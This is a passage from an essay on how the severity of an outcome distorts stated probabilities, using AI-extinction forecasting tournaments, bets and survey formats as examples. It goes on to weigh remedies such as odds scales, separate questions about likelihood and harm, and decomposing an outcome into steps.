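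A severity weight of 8 among the experts alone would produce the difference between 3% and 0.38%, which is about 2.1 in log-odds. But the groups also came from different backgrounds. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about extinction is common in that movement.

Participants who better predicted other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Karger and colleagues (2025) add that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. The proponents' own forecasts were especially extreme only at long range.

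A severity effect is one possible explanation for these results. Fear might raise someone's estimate, and she might then assume that others see the same danger. But someone persuaded by arguments could also reach a high estimate and make the same mistake about others. Where most people give low probabilities, the mistake also makes low forecasters look good at predicting other people's forecasts. Suppose the group's median is 1% and everyone guesses that it equals their own forecast. Someone at 0.5% misses by half a percentage point and someone at 20% misses by 19 points, although neither knows anything about the others.

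The proponents' overestimates are some evidence against deliberate exaggeration. Someone who believed 1% and said 10% as a warning would know her figure was inflated, so she would have little reason to use it to predict what others would say. She might still expect others to exaggerate too, but it seems more likely that the proponents believed their own numbers. If severity affected their forecasts, it probably did so by changing their beliefs, and a reward for honest reporting wouldn't undo that.

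The tournament also can't separate the effect of severity from that of distance in time, because its extinction questions concerned outcomes that were both very harmful and far in the future. Karger and colleagues favour distance as the explanation, suggesting that people look for evidence that confirms their views when embarrassing feedback is far away. An organiser could test the two explanations by asking the same proponents about harmless AI developments in 2100 and harmful ones next year. Their answers should be extreme only for the harmful developments if severity is the cause, and only for the developments in 2100 if distance is.

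### Published medians as anchors

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that reciprocal scoring depends on two assumptions: that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that forecasters have no better way to predict each other than to seek the truth. They doubt the first for AI extinction because there is so little evidence to find. The second is now doubtful too, because the 2022 tournament published its medians. Future forecasters could start from those medians and adjust them slightly, which would make estimates converge without new evidence.

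The designers' formula shows how long an inflated median might last. Suppose a tournament publishes a median of 3%, but everyone in the next one believes 0.4%. Each forecaster expects the others to repeat 3%, and gives the prize nine times as much weight as the truth. Her best answer is (0.4 + 9 × 3)/10, or 2.74%. If the organisers publish that figure and forecasters again expect the others to repeat it, the next median is about 2.5%. After ten rounds it is still 1.3%, although everyone has believed 0.4% throughout. A larger prize would slow the correction further.

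The designers have a partial defence. They recruit people who care about the truth as well as the prize, and a period of independent work like the one in the Covid study limits anchoring within a tournament. They also describe scores based on other people's judgments as a "silver standard", to be trusted only when they reduce noise or bias, or help predict real outcomes. Months of discussion in the 2022 tournament changed few minds, which suggests that people don't simply converge on a common number. But the bonus there was for predicting other people's forecasts, so participants could earn it without changing their own. Keeping the medians secret until the next tournament had finished would be a stronger protection, though policymakers would have to wait for the numbers.

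### Markets that resolve themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market based on this idea. Forecasters report one at a time after seeing the earlier reports, and after each report the market has a fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the final forecast serves as a stand-in for the truth, because the final forecaster has seen the most information. The organiser pays most of the earlier forecasters for how far they moved the market towards that forecast, and gives the last few a flat fee. The final forecaster doesn't know in advance that she will be last, so she has little opportunity to manipulate the result.

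The proof assumes that everyone starts from the same prior beliefs and can use others' reports to work out what they know. The second assumption would fail if severity affected people's reports differently. If a forecast jumps from 1% to 9.2%, the next forecaster can't tell whether the previous one had new evidence or was being cautious. If she wrongly assumes it was evidence, she will build on the inflated figure, and the market may reward the person who inflated it.

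Few studies have tested such markets. *Self-resolving information markets* reports a laboratory experiment in which trading was very similar to trading in ordinary markets. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical and compares a market that pays out on its own closing price to a bubble with no fundamental value. More recent work is still theoretical. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) questions the assumption that everyone takes part exactly once, and *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) argues for a play-money version but doesn't test it. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether these markets work, let alone whether they shrink a severity effect.

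### Bets paid in advance

People can bet on extinction if the doubter pays first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that AI will probably destroy humanity. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes Caplan paying Greg Colburn $250 on the same terms, for a repayment of $500.

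The terms seem to imply a probability of 50%. Yudkowsky receives $100 and expects to repay 200·(1 − p) dollars, which is less than $100 if p is above 50%. But the repayment comes 13 years later, and it might not come at all. Let i be the yearly interest rate above inflation, and d the chance that he fails to repay even though the world survives. The bet breaks even when

100·(1 + i)¹³ = 200·(1 − p)·(1 − d)

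The next table shows the value of p at which this happens.

| Interest rate above inflation | Break-even p, repayment certain | Break-even p, 20% chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 38% |
| 2% | 35% | 19% |
| 3% | 27% | 8% |
| 5% | 6% | None |

At 5% interest with a 20% chance of default, the doubter expects to lose money even if he is certain the world will survive. The two sides may also face different interest rates, so a bet doesn't prove that they disagree. Even if both put the chance of the world ending at 10%, they could both gain from the bet if the believer would otherwise borrow at 6% above inflation and the doubter would otherwise save at 2%.

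A prepaid bet makes exaggeration costly and pays the believer while money is still useful to him. But he has to spend the money to benefit. If he keeps it to repay his debt, he gains very little from having been right. He might also accept a bet he expects to lose, because $100 is a small price for drawing attention to the danger.

Offering the same person two prepaid bets, one on a severe event and one on an equally likely mild event, would cancel out the effects of interest and default. But the results would be hard to interpret at low probabilities. Suppose someone thinks the mild event has a 1% chance and would promise to repay at most $200 if it doesn't happen. If severity raises her estimate for the severe event to 9.2%, she would promise at most $218. A tenfold increase in the odds would raise the repayment by only 9%, a difference that ordinary haggling could easily hide.

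## Frequencies, odds and comparison scales

Prizes and bets try to change what a forecaster gains from an answer. It is cheaper to change the form of the answer by editing the questionnaire. An organisation can do this as easily for extinction as for rain, because it needs no prize money and doesn't have to observe the outcome.

A frequency-format question asks for a count, such as "how many in 1,000", instead of a percentage. This is meant to make a forecaster think about a whole class of similar cases, most of which end harmlessly, rather than picture the one in which the river floods her home.

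Answers of the form "1 in X" also let people express very small probabilities. In a 2015 survey about threats to humanity, Randle and Eckersley used a scale whose lowest point was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance". Anyone who believed the probability was 1 in 100,000 had to overstate it a thousandfold, even if they were calm. An empty percentage box has no such minimum, but people must enter 1 in 15 million as 0.0000067%, and one misplaced zero changes the log-odds by 2.3, as much as a severity weight of 10 would.

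A scale's lower limit can also hide a severity effect. Suppose people believe the probability of an outcome is 0.001%, but fear would lead them to state 0.01% when the outcome is severe. A scale that starts at 1% records the same answer for the mild and severe versions in a matched pair.

### What people read into "possibly"

Many organisations still communicate probabilities in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change prescribes negative phrases such as "unlikely" for low probabilities. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025) suggests that these phrases might make readers doubt the underlying evidence.

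Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, found that the number people assign to a probability phrase depends on how severe and how common they think the event is, though neither factor explained all of the variation. In one of their scenarios, which Patt and Schrag (2003) describe in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, a doctor mentions a "slight chance" of warts, an ulcer or skin cancer. These conditions differ in frequency as well as harm. *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* reports that both professional weather forecasters and students read words like "possible" as higher probabilities when the event was more common. Because severe illnesses tend to be rarer, this tendency can mask part of a severity effect.

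Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), chose two conditions that were about equally common in France, deafness and insomnia. They asked 810 people to imagine being told by their family doctor that they would "possibly" develop each one in the coming year. Participants rated how well ten percentages, from 10% to 100%, matched what the doctor thought. The best match averaged 67% for deafness and 59% for insomnia. The gap is about 0.34 in log-odds, or a severity weight of 1.4.

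Participants also said why they thought the doctor had used the word. For deafness, 60% thought he was being tactful rather than unsure, compared with 17% for insomnia. People who thought he was being tactful gave much higher estimates, since a doctor who softens bad news probably thinks it is true. The 295 people who thought he was only unsure in both cases gave almost identical estimates, 56% for deafness and 57% for insomnia.

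The averages suggest that tact explains most of the gap. For insomnia, people who heard tact answered 14 points higher than people who heard uncertainty. For deafness, the share hearing tact rose from 17% to 60%, which alone would have raised the average by 6 of the 8 points observed. However, participants explained the doctor's motives after giving their numbers, so someone who chose a high number out of worry might have decided afterwards that the doctor was being kind.

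Harris and Corner (2011) found that people also took phrases about environmental risks to mean higher probabilities when the outcome was more severe. Politeness is a less natural explanation there, because nobody is breaking bad news to a patient. Harris (2022) cites their paper among five that report an effect of severity on the interpretation of such phrases, and also cites evidence that patients perceive risks as higher when they hear them described in words rather than numbers.

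Numerical answers solve the problem of interpretation, but they don't stop a forecaster from exaggerating or correct a probability judgment that fear has already inflated. Readers also don't always react consistently to a precise number. In Windschitl and Weber's experiments, reported in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70% — right?*, participants read experts' numerical forecasts and then rated how certain the events seemed on scales without numbers. Their ratings still changed with the context.

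### What counts are good for

The best-known evidence for frequency formats comes from Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), who studied Bayesian reasoning, which means updating a probability given new evidence. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and that a test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Many people put the chance that someone with a positive result is ill near 80%.

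The same problem is easier in counts. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the other 990, 99 test positive. So 8 of the 107 people with positive results are ill, or about 7.5%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that people solved problems like this much more often when the information came as counts. The counts already reflect how rare the disease is, so readers don't need a multiplication step that many people forget.

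This is good evidence about arithmetic, but not about severity. The participants had all the numbers they needed, and the correct answer would have been the same for a fatal disease as for a rash. Counts might help a forecaster who overestimates the probability of a disaster because she has forgotten how rare it is, but they would help just as much with an equally rare mild event. They would reduce the gap between her two estimates only if the disaster's severity had made her forget its rarity.

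Frequency questions also require cases to count. A hydrologist asked to imagine 1,000 Januaries with the river at its present height can draw on records of a few dozen. Someone forecasting an AI catastrophe has to imagine 1,000 worlds like this one, with no record of how any of them turned out. The forecaster may simply decide on 5% and convert it to 50 worlds, in which case the frequency format has not changed the judgment.

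### Clinicians and violent patients

In *Violence risk assessment and risk communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) tested answer formats by giving forensic psychologists and psychiatrists summaries of real patients and asking how likely each patient was to harm someone after leaving hospital. Releasing a violent patient may look like a much worse mistake than keeping a harmless one too long, since a clinician may face an inquiry for the first but usually not for the second.

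In an earlier paper, *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* (1995), Slovic and Monahan had found that judgments of this kind depended strongly on the form of the answer scale, and suggested that people do not hold a consistent numerical probability in their heads. In the later studies, clinicians gave lower probabilities when the scale had more options for small ones. A clinician who thinks of a patient as "fairly low risk" might pick the third option from the bottom, which is 20% on a scale marked 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, but 1% on a scale that begins 0, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100. Neither asking for counts instead of percentages nor instructing clinicians in making such judgments removed this effect.

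Frequencies had two other, opposite effects. Clinicians who answered on a frequency scale gave lower likelihoods on average than those who answered on a probability scale. But clinicians who read that a patient's risk was "2 out of 10" thought him much more dangerous than those who read "20%". Slovic and colleagues attribute this to the more frightening images that frequencies evoke. A reader of "2 out of 10" can picture the two patients who attack someone.

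As Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues describe in *Communicating violence risk*, clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital when the risk of violence was given as "20 out of 100 patients" than as "20% likely". The researchers reason that if mental images cause this difference, a vivid description of the violence should also make clinicians more cautious.

An organisation could therefore ask for counts but publish percentages. That would be harder in a tournament with discussion, because forecasters who read one another's answers as counts would also see the frightening frequencies. Even a forecaster working alone would see them in her own answers. For the same stated likelihood, clinicians judged the risk to be higher when they had answered on a frequency scale, so a lower number did not always mean less alarm.

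The response rates in the survey series were low, at 28%, 42.6% and 46.6% (Slovic and Monahan, 2013, *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication, 1996-1998*). This matters less for comparisons between formats than for the level of the answers, but the clinicians who didn't respond may have been less interested in probabilities and perhaps more easily swayed by how they were presented.

The larger limitation is that every question concerned violence. Without an equally likely mild outcome for comparison, we can't tell whether a frequency scale lowered the answers because the outcomes were severe or would have lowered any answer. The experiments on catching Ebola did vary severity, and the "1 in X" format raised people's impressions of severe and mild outcomes by about the same amount, so the gap between them barely changed. But those participants read odds written by someone else, and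 producing odds might have a different effect.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

A survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament shows how much a new format can change answers about extinction. Bridget Williams and the institute report that the participants were 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

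In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in a "1 in X" chance of each catastrophe. The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million. The institute's report gives 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, though some accounts use that figure for extinction overall.

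| | Percentage | "1 in X", after examples | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 13.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 13.3 |
| Gap between the two, in log-odds | 0.95 | 0.69 | |

If people really believed the probability was 1 in 15 million, it would take a severity weight of about 790,000 to turn that into 5%. The orchard experiments suggested weights of 1.1 to 1.2. Severity is therefore very unlikely to explain most of the difference, and the new method must have changed something else about how people chose a number.

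The table also shows that the answers to both questions fell by nearly the same factor. People still attributed roughly half of the risk to AI, but they now thought the risk was hundreds of thousands of times smaller. Because the comparison had no mild outcome, it shows only that the answers fell, not whether the severity effect shrank.

The follow-up also changed several things at once: people answered in odds instead of percentages, saw examples of rare events, and were answering for a second time. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested a way to separate the effects of the first two. One group would see the rare examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. Another would see odds with only common examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five and a 1 in 100 lifetime chance of dying in a car accident. If the second group still gave odds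 of 1 in millions, the odds format would be the likely cause.

Adding a severe and a mild version of each question would turn this into a test of the severity effect. It would need more people than tests of most other designs, because answers in odds can range from 1 in 10 to 1 in a trillion. Suppose the standard deviation in log-odds is 2 when people answer in percentages and 6 when they answer in odds. Detecting a change of 1 in the gap between the severe and mild versions would then take about 630 people in each of four groups, compared with 125 if the standard deviation were 2 for both formats.

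Another commenter thought that many people want to say that extinction is possible but extremely unlikely, and look for a number that conveys this. People see percentages in election forecasts, where 1% is tiny, and odds in lotteries, where only one in several million seems tiny. If this is right, people translate the same phrase into both the percentage and the odds they give. Asking for a number then spares the reader from interpreting "extremely unlikely", but the forecaster has already interpreted it in a way that depends on the response format.

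It is hard to know which median is closer to the truth. Jean-Marc Salotti estimated in 2022, partly from the record of impacts on the Moon, that the chance of an extinction-sized asteroid hitting Earth in the next century is about 1 in 300 million. The public's median answer in odds, which covers extinction from all causes, is only 20 times as high, leaving very little probability for nuclear war or engineered pandemics. But the answers in percentages look doubtful too. In earlier work by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%.

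### Would experts move as far?

An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected the format to matter less to experts, who mostly held views on these topics already, and to superforecasters, who are more fluent with probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would be a serious problem only if it still moved answers by a large factor, and nobody knows how much it would move them. If odds lowered the AI experts' median of 3% by just a factor of 1,000, the median would be about 1 in 33,000, and policymakers might treat it very differently.

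Some tournament participants gave very small numbers without examples to guide them. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 13 of 161 forecasts implied a yearly risk of about 1 in 8 trillion or less. Other forecasts, mostly from superforecasters, were exactly zero. Those forecasters probably meant "negligible", but a literal zero means that no evidence could change their minds. The "1 in X" format has the small advantage that no value of X gives zero.

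Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, the institute's plan for work after the tournament, had already listed finding and validating better methods as a research goal. No one seems to have published a comparison of percentages and odds among experts since.

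### Logarithmic scales

A logarithmic scale gives each power of ten the same amount of space. A slider might run from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million, with 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on at equal intervals. Forecasters can then see the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million as easily as the difference between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, without counting zeros. A questionnaire can do the same in two steps, by asking first for a power of ten and then for a more exact figure.

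The disadvantage is that whoever draws the scale has to decide where it ends. The middle of this slider is 1 in 10,000. If it ran to 1 in a billion, the middle would be 1 in 100,000. An uncertain forecaster may start near the middle and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Percentages have the same problem, with a middle at 50%.

Anchoring can make a format look better than it is. Let L be the log-odds of a forecaster's belief, S the amount that severity would add, and A the log-odds at the anchor. If the anchor has weight a, between 0 and 1, she states log-odds of

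(1 − a)·(L + S) + a·A

For the mild half of a matched pair, S is zero, so the gap between the severe and mild answers is (1 − a)·S. If the anchor's weight, a, is one half, the format shrinks a gap of 2.3 to 1.15 and appears to halve the severity effect, but it shrinks differences based on evidence by the same proportion. Two harmless events with known probabilities of 1% and 10% differ by 2.4 in log-odds, and the respondent would place them 1.2 apart.

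An analyst can include a few questions with known probabilities to check whether a format reduces the effect of severity or just compresses all answers. The format reduces the effect of severity specifically only if it shrinks the gap between severe and mild outcomes by a larger proportion than it shrinks the differences between answers to the known-probability questions. Giving different forecasters scales with different endpoints would also let the analyst estimate how strongly the scale anchors their answers. If the midpoints of two scales differ by a factor of ten and the average answers differ by a factor of three, the anchor has a weight of about one half on a log scale.

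This formula assumes that severity affects the judgment before the anchor does. If a forecaster instead picked a position on the scale and then moved it up as a warning, they would add all of S at the end, and the scale would not shrink the gap.

### Ranking against known risks

An organisation can ask forecasters whether a catastrophe is more or less likely than events with known probabilities, instead of asking them for a number. Repeated coin tosses make a convenient scale. The chance of ten heads in a row is about 1 in 1,000, and the chance of twenty is about 1 in a million. A forecaster who thinks the catastrophe is less likely than ten heads in a row but more likely than twenty has narrowed its probability to a thousandfold range.

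There is some evidence that comparisons help people understand small risks. When Siegrist and colleagues tested four ways of presenting the chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome, people distinguished between two levels of risk only on a scale that also showed other risks.

The choice of comparison changes how large a risk feels. *Context and the Interpretation of Likelihood Information* (Windschitl, Martin and Flugstad, 2002) reports four experiments in which people read about the symptoms and prevalence of invented diseases. Participants judged how vulnerable one group was, such as women, by comparing its rate with that of another group, such as men. A given rate among women seemed more worrying when the rate among men was low than when it was high.

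This contrast effect may have contributed to the fall in the institute's survey. A 1 in 100 chance of extinction looks enormous next to a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning. Someone who wants to convey that extinction is very unlikely will therefore choose a much smaller number than she would if the comparison were a coin toss. Anchoring on the rare examples would also lower her answer, so the survey cannot separate the two effects.

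A ladder does not remove the severity effect by itself, because the forecaster can express the same exaggeration in coin tosses. If fear makes a flood seem as likely as four heads in a row, while an equally likely power cut seems only as likely as seven, the forecaster places the flood three rungs higher, a gap of about 2.1 in log-odds.

A more promising comparison uses a known risk that is equally severe. Suppose a forecaster believes that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction and an asteroid has a 1 in 300 million chance, and fear multiplies her odds for both by ten. The ratio of her AI odds to her asteroid odds is still about 3 million, because the tenfold increase cancels out. The analyst can then multiply Salotti's estimate for the asteroid by that ratio to recover the 1%.

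This requires her to fear both outcomes equally, but she may not, because Harris's results suggest that the severity effect depends on whether anyone can act on the estimate. It also requires an accurate belief about asteroids. If she believes that the chance of extinction is 1 in a million from asteroids and 1 in 100 from AI, her ratio is only about 10,000, and the analyst infers that she gives AI a 1 in 30,000 chance. Telling her the correct asteroid figure would not fix this, because she would then compare a figure unaffected by her fear with one inflated by it, and none of her exaggeration about AI would cancel out.

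## Asking about likelihood and badness separately

A forecaster who places a flood on a ladder of coin tosses can still give only one answer. If she thinks the town council is complacent about floods, she can tell them only by placing the flood higher. Decision analysts, who help people structure difficult choices, would ask her separately how likely the flood is, how much harm it would do and what the council should do about it.

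Suppose evacuating the town would do 10 units of harm. The forecaster thinks a flood would do 200 units, while the council thinks it would do 50. Evacuation is worthwhile if the probability of a flood times its harm exceeds 10, so the forecaster would evacuate above 5% and the council only above 20%. She believes the chance is 8%. If she says so, everyone stays at home, so she says 21%. If the council had also asked about the harm and accepted her figure of 200, she could have said 8% and the town would still have been evacuated.

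This depends on the council using her second answer. If it asks about the harm and then keeps its own figure of 50, she has the same reason to exaggerate as before. A second question also doesn't correct the estimate of a forecaster whose fear has already raised her belief to 21%.

Some people may exaggerate only because they want to express a view that nobody has asked for. Gal and Rucker (2011), who study consumers, call this response substitution. For example, a diner who was served rudely may give the food a low rating if the form has no question about service. In a study of American politics, Yair and Huber (2020) found that people rated a stranger as less attractive when the stranger supported the other party, but this bias shrank when people could also rate the stranger's values. These results are encouraging for asking about likelihood and badness separately, although neither study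 asked about probabilities.

### The decision analysts' interview

The best-known protocol for getting probabilities from experts comes from the Stanford Research Institute. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, 1975) describes the practice of the institute's decision analysts. An earlier version of the paper appears in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, edited by Howard and Matheson (1984). Under the protocol, likelihood and value are judged by different people and at different stages. The decision maker is responsible for the choice, and the analysis uses his preferences, but he may name an expert to judge an uncertain quantity, such as the height of a river. The analysts put values on the possible outcomes in one phase, collect probabilities in the next, and then assess the decision maker's attitude to risk. A hydrologist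 can therefore give probabilities for the river's height without saying how bad a flood would be.

One of the protocol's rules is especially relevant to severity because it requires analysts to define the uncertain quantity so that the expert doesn't think her own decision can affect it. For example, an expert estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe may wonder whether to assume that governments will heed her warning. An analyst could remove this doubt by asking for the chance of a catastrophe if governments pass no new laws.

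The other rule is that a question should pass the clairvoyant test, meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking for clarification. "The price of wheat in 1974" fails, because the clairvoyant would need to know which wheat, on which day and at which exchange. The closing price of durum wheat on a given date at a named exchange passes. "Will AI have terrible consequences?" also fails, because a clairvoyant who saw every event of the next century would still have to ask what counts as terrible. The expert has to decide that for herself, so her probability will depend on her values even if she reports it honestly.

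*A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) divides the interview into five stages: motivating, structuring, conditioning, encoding and verifying. The analyst first explains the purpose and looks for any reason the expert might have to give a biased answer. They then agree on an exact definition of the quantity. During conditioning, the analyst helps the expert balance general information, such as how often similar rivers flood, with specific information, such as this week's rain. The analyst asks for probabilities only after these steps, then checks whether the expert believes the probabilities given.

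One tool for the encoding stage is a probability wheel, a disc with an orange sector and a blue one. The expert chooses between two bets, which pay the same imaginary prize if the river floods or if a pointer lands on orange. The analyst adjusts the orange sector until the expert has no preference between the bets. If orange then covers 8% of the disc, her judged probability of a flood is 8%. She never has to name a number, so she has less opportunity to pick one because it sounds alarming. But the wheel is a form of probability matching, so it shares that method's weakness when the event would harm her.

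The manual defines bias as a gap between a person's response and an accurate description of what she knows, so the interview is mainly a way to bring her stated probability closer to her judged one. Its designers draw on years of consulting and on psychological experiments, but this evidence doesn't include a comparison of severe and mild outcomes under the protocol. The interview also takes hours of an analyst's time, which is reasonable for a few hydrologists but expensive for a survey of 2,000 AI researchers.

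### Remedies for cautious estimates

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, list the undesirability of an event among the biases that distort expert judgment. They class it as motivational and consider all motivational biases hard to correct. They recommend using several experts with different points of view, using scoring rules or hypothetical bets, and breaking the event into parts.

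They are inconsistent about the direction of the bias. In their table, they describe a desire to be prudent and cite risk assessments that are deliberately "conservative", which in that field means overstating the danger. In their text, they say that people assign lower probabilities to undesirable events. An analyst who always adjusted in one direction could make an estimate worse, but a hypothetical bet can reveal either mistake. Suppose a forecaster says that a flood has a 34% chance, and the analyst offers her a ticket for $34 that pays $100 if it floods. The price is fair if she believes 34%. But if she believes 5%, the ticket is worth only $5 to her, so she'll refuse it, and the analyst can ask her to reconsider. A forecaster who had said 1% but believed 5% would be eager to buy a ticket for $1.

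Montibeller and von Winterfeldt describe a similar check on an expert's median, the value she thinks the quantity is equally likely to fall above or below. They write that most experts strongly prefer one side of the bet and are then easily persuaded to move the median. Experts may move it because the bet helped them see what they believe, or because they defer to an analyst who seems to have caught them in a mistake.

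Consulting several experts helps if their errors differ. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend a procedure used in a risk analysis of nuclear power plants. The experts discussed their concerns, then studied the problem separately. They met again to compare approaches without revealing their probabilities, and each gave an analyst a private estimate. After seeing everyone's results, they could revise their own, and the analysts averaged the final answers without requiring agreement. This procedure limits group pressure, but if severity shifts all the experts' estimates in the same direction, averaging doesn't remove the shift.

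A stricter separation would keep the people who estimate likelihood from learning how severe the outcome would be. An engineer can estimate how often a valve sticks without knowing whether it controls a fountain or a reactor. If the engineer couldn't guess which, severity couldn't affect the estimate. This separation is possible for valves, and perhaps for the software filters that block an AI agent's messages, but not for human extinction, because asking a specialist how likely it is reveals the harm.

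### Breaking an outcome into neutral steps

Many of the events leading to a frightening outcome may not be frightening themselves. A forecaster can estimate the chance of each event, given that the earlier ones have happened, and the analyst multiplies the estimates. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) illustrates the method with the chance of drawing two aces in a row from a pack of cards. Few people could state that chance directly, but most can work out 4/52 for the first ace and 3/51 for the second, which multiply to about 0.45%.

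Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI disaster requires four technical developments followed by a lethal accident, and believes each of the five steps has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened. Her beliefs imply a 3.1% chance of disaster. If she answers a single question about the disaster with a severity weight of 10, she'll say 24%. If she answers five questions and only the last one frightens her, she'll say 50% four times and 91% once, and the product is 5.7%. Even if she gave the last step 100%, the product would be only 6.25%.

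The method protects the estimate only if most of the improbability lies in the neutral steps. Suppose instead that one technical step has a 50% chance and one lethal step has a 6.25% chance. The total is still 3.1%, but a weight of 10 raises the answer for the lethal step to 40% and the total to 20%, nearly as high as the answer to the single question.

Splitting a question into steps can also make the severity effect larger. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk by 2070 in six steps, with original probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. If a forecaster with the same beliefs knew where the steps led and doubled the odds of each one as a precaution, the product would be about 18%. To inflate the answer that much in a single question, she would have to multiply the odds by almost four. The risk assessments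 that Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite have this problem because they make a cautious assumption at every step.

Different people could answer questions about different steps, so that few would be thinking about the final harm. But each later question has to state what has already happened, and a question beginning "Suppose an AI system has escaped and gained control of a power grid" is no longer neutral.

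The direct evidence for decomposition is weak. According to Wright and colleagues, decomposition makes people's probabilities more consistent with one another, but in a 1988 experiment, the recombined forecasts were no better calibrated than direct forecasts. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. People whose answers were more consistent weren't better calibrated either. One possible reason is that the experimenters had chosen the parts, so Wright and colleagues suggest letting experts break up a problem in their own way. This might improve accuracy, but a frightened expert could choose steps that are all about the disaster. The experiment did not compare severe outcomes with mild ones, so it shows only that decomposition doesn't reliably improve forecasts in general.

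### Can scientists leave the costs to others?

Asking about likelihood and harm separately assumes that an expert can judge likelihood without considering harm. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't do their work without considering the consequences of error. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner's examples were a drug that might contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient and a batch of belt buckles that might be defective.

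The argument is easy to put in numbers. Let A be the cost of accepting a false hypothesis and B the cost of rejecting a true one. Accepting is better when p is above

A / (A + B)

If wrongly declaring the drug safe is 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the scientist should accept that it is safe only when the probability that it is safe is above 99.9%. If wrongly approving the buckles is four times as bad as wrongly rejecting them, a probability of 80% is enough.

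Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report a hypothesis's probability instead of accepting or rejecting it, and leave each user to compare that probability with a threshold. He pointed out that a hypothesis can matter to many decisions with different stakes, so no single choice to accept it could suit them all.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 80%, and must decide whether the evidence for it is strong enough. Jeffrey denied that having a degree of belief means accepting a claim about it. This seems right, since a forecaster can be 80% confident of rain without first deciding whether to accept that she is. The decision analysts follow Jeffrey here, and the severity effect is a failure to do what he recommended,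 but it doesn't show that doing so is impossible.

Heather Douglas (2000) raises an objection that is harder to answer. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, she argues that scientists also make choices like Rudner's while producing the evidence. One of her examples is research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists disagreed about which changes in the rats' livers were tumours, and counting borderline cases as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous. Jeffrey could reply that a pathologist should report a probability for each slide. But the pathologist also has to decide how long to examine each slide and which samples to discard as damaged, and can't attach a probability to every such choice.

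If Douglas is right, a separate question about harm comes too late to remove all the influence of values on a forecast. An AI researcher who searches hard for flaws in reassuring arguments, but not in alarming ones, will have a higher p before anyone asks for her forecast. A separate question could still remove any further caution she adds when she reports her answer.

### Doctors, underwriters and risk matrices

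Doctors are a good group for studying a severity effect, because missing a serious disease is often much worse than treating a healthy patient. Wallsten's 1981 study, in which doctors reading scans judged tumours too likely, is frequently cited as an example, but tumours were also the rarer diagnosis. Roy Poses and colleagues (1985) found that experienced physicians usually overestimated the chance that a patient with a sore throat had a streptococcal infection. Caution could explain this, since the infection can occasionally damage the heart and an antibiotic is cheap. But the study didn't vary how harmful it would be to miss an infection, so the physicians may just not have known how rare it was among their patients.

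In a later experiment, *You Can Lead a Horse to Water* (1995), Poses, Cebul and Wigton taught physicians to judge these probabilities better. Their estimates improved, but their prescribing did not change accordingly. This is consistent with the idea behind separate questions, because the physicians could state lower probabilities and still treat just as cautiously. Alternatively, they may already have been deciding whether to prescribe and then choosing a probability to match.

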